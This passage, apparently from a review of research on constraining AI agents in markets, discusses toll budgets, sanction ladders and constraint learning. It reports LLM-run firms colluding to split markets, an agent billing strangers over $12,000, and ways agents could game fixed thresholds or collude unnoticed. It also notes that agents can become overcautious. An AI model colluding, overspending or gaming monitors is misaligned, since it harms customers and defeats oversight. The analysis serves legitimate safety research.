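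The agent starts with a budget for tolls. Before each action, a gate makes a cautious estimate of the toll. If the estimate exceeds what is left of the budget, the gate blocks the action, substitutes the default or asks a person. With a budget of 100 dollars, the agent could send at most five of these invoices. Such a gate might have limited the language model that billed strangers for more than 12,000 dollars, because it can stop invoices before they go out.

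Chen proves that if the estimates are high enough with a given probability, the true tolls stay within the budget with at least that probability. An agent also can't save money by splitting a large action into small ones, because the toll depends on total exposure. Suppose the toll on a total of $E$ dollars is $E^2/1000$. The toll on one payment of 100 dollars is 10 dollars, and ten payments of 10 dollars incur the same total toll. But two companies that pay 50 dollars each owe 2.50 each, or 5 in total, unless the contract treats them as one. Chen says the proof doesn't cover this kind of evasion.

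It also doesn't show that tolls make anyone better off. An agent might respond to a toll by choosing something worse that the contract doesn't price, and the loss $L$ includes a stranger's loss only if the contract specifies it. Chen reports no experiments, but a companion paper, *Insuring Every Action* (2026), sorts actions into seven classes, from reading data to making outside commitments, and measures what share of them the gate permits at each level of reserve capital. In every setting tested, the gate refused actions when reserves were low and permitted more as reserves grew. These results show that the gate can operate, but they don't show that its tolls match the harm.

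For a shop, the method seems better suited to payments and invoices than to prices, which have no obvious safe default. An agent that ignores a refund request takes no action, so it incurs no penalty unless the contract makes paying valid refunds the default.

### A public ladder of sanctions

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence for any of these proposals. In its simulation, two firms run by language models chose how much of two products to sell, and prices fell as output rose. Without intervention, the agents tended to divide the market, each concentrating on one product.

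In one version, the researchers added a written ban on collusion to the agents' instructions. In another, they published a graph of permitted states and the sanctions that lead from one to the next. A firm begins as active, can be warned, fined and suspended, and can work its way back through good conduct. Fines start at 35 per cent of a round's profit and rise to 75 and then 100 per cent. A separate program with fixed rules checks for four warning signs: sudden moves in the same direction, unusually similar quantities, high concentration and specialisation in one product. Each round, both agents receive a notice explaining their status and how to recover.

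The design follows a condition for deterrence, $pS\ge\Delta\pi$, where $p$ is the probability of a sanction, $S$ is its cost and $\Delta\pi$ is the gain from collusion. In the two-firm pricing market, the gain is 30 per cent of the collusive profit. To deter collusion, the authority would have to impose a 35 per cent fine in at least 87 per cent of rounds, or a 75 per cent fine in at least 41 per cent of rounds.

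The researchers ran each version 90 times, across three models and their pairings, and graded collusion from 0 to 4.

| | No rules | Written ban | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The sanctions reduced the average grade in all six combinations of models, so the effect probably doesn't depend on one particular model. The written ban made little difference overall, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement was frequent, with 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the agents were responding to penalties they received and not just to the threat of them.

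The benefit to buyers is less certain. The grade depends on concentration and specialisation, which are also two of the signs that trigger sanctions, so the agents may have learned to avoid those signs without competing harder. Lower profits suggest that buyers gained something, but the fines account for part of the fall.

Firms could collude without changing their market shares. Suppose two firms make a product for 40 dollars a unit, and its price is $100-Q/2$ when they produce $Q$ units in total. If they compete, each makes 40 units, the price is 60 and each earns 800. If each cuts back to 30 units, the price is 70 and each earns 900. Both still have half the market, so concentration hasn't changed, and the two firms' quantities match in both cases. Only the cut itself might look suspicious, and the firms could make it gradually.

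Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents may game fixed thresholds. One condition for lifting a sanction is a concentration index of at most 0.65, which allows one of two firms to keep up to 77 per cent of a product's sales. Suspension can also hurt the people it should protect, because removing one of two sellers leaves the other with a monopoly.

### Who controls the measure

The four proposals put different people in charge of measuring harm.

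| Proposal | Who measures harm | Who sets the limit | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues | The affected parties, by reporting values | Nobody for the charge, a regulator for the permits | Its own charge, and in the permit example both firms' holdings |
| Helou | The payer, from its own losses | The payer, by choosing what to buy | The payment offered for each action |
| Chen | A simulator or statistical model | The contract that fixes defaults and the budget | Whether the gate lets an action through |
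| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | A program with fixed rules | The designers, after pilot runs | A notice of its status each round |

Most of the parties who might measure harm have an interest in the result. A payer will focus on its own losses, and a firm that writes its own contract for tolls would probably leave out its customers' losses. A regulator has less reason to leave them out but also knows less about the firm's costs. Who measures harm may matter more to buyers than whether the agent faces a cap or a charge.

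Scores used in training can leave buyers out in the same way, as Agent Bazaar's did by giving no weight to low prices.

### Learning the limit from examples

People often recognise bad conduct that they couldn't have described in advance. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, use this ability to train an agent whose designer can't write down the constraint. Their method needs only a label for each episode that says whether it was safe or unsafe as a whole. It then works out which steps were to blame by splitting the probability that an episode is safe into one factor per step:

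$$\hat P(\text{safe})=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat P^{\Delta}_t$$

Suppose the model estimates the chance that a shop's whole week will be safe at 98 per cent after Monday, 95 per cent after Tuesday and 38 per cent after Wednesday. The factors are 0.98, 0.97 and 0.40, so Wednesday gets most of the blame. The agent then maximises its reward while keeping the estimated share of safe episodes above a chosen level, which was 90 per cent in the experiments.

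Low and Kumar tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, such as running and circling. The true rule allowed 25 units of cost per episode, but the agent never saw the costs or the limit. It kept its average cost below 25 in all 12 tasks. In one running task, a simpler method that estimated the costs and the limit separately had an average cost of nearly 100. In the same task, Low and Kumar's agent earned about a fifth less reward than one that knew the rule.

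These results show that an agent can recover a hidden rule from very limited feedback, but the conditions were favourable. A script applied the true rule to every episode, so the labels were consistent and correct. In eight of the tasks, the method used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled episodes, in addition to its initial training data. If an episode were a month of trading, one shop would need more than 400 years to produce 5,000. A developer with thousands of shops could collect that many in a month, but someone would still have to label each one.

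The method also assumes that nothing can make an unsafe episode safe again. Low and Kumar reasonably argue that this holds in most safety-critical settings, since a car can't undo a crash. But shops can often put their mistakes right. If a shop wrongly refuses a refund on Monday and pays it with an apology on Tuesday, the week may end well, but a model of this kind can't raise the probability that the episode is safe. The agent could learn that there is no point in making amends once it has wronged a customer.

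Labels are also limited to what the labeller can see. A labeller who reads a shop's emails and refund requests could mark the month in which it cheated 50 customers, but one who sees only two shops' prices can't tell collusion from a rise in costs. Two labellers who define collusion differently would teach the agent different rules from the same records.

Another approach learns from experts' behaviour instead of labels. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the usual method, which assumes that the experts maximise a known reward within an unknown constraint. A program trains an agent to maximise that reward, then looks for states that the agent visits and the experts avoid. It penalises those states, retrains the agent and repeats. If good shopkeepers never ignore a valid refund request, even though ignoring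 it would earn money, the program can infer that a constraint forbids it.

With this approach, an agent can become too cautious if it treats everything the experts didn't do as dangerous. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) addresses this with a Q-learning method that values each action by both its expected reward and an estimate of how safe the resulting states are. This lets the agent try promising actions at some risk of an unsafe step.

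Both methods depend on experts who behave well, which is a stronger assumption in a market than on a road. Drivers who avoid collisions protect themselves and everyone else, but shopkeepers who avoid price wars may be protecting their profits at their customers' expense. If a program learned from sellers in a collusive market, where none of them took the easy profit from undercutting the others, it could learn to classify price cuts as unsafe.
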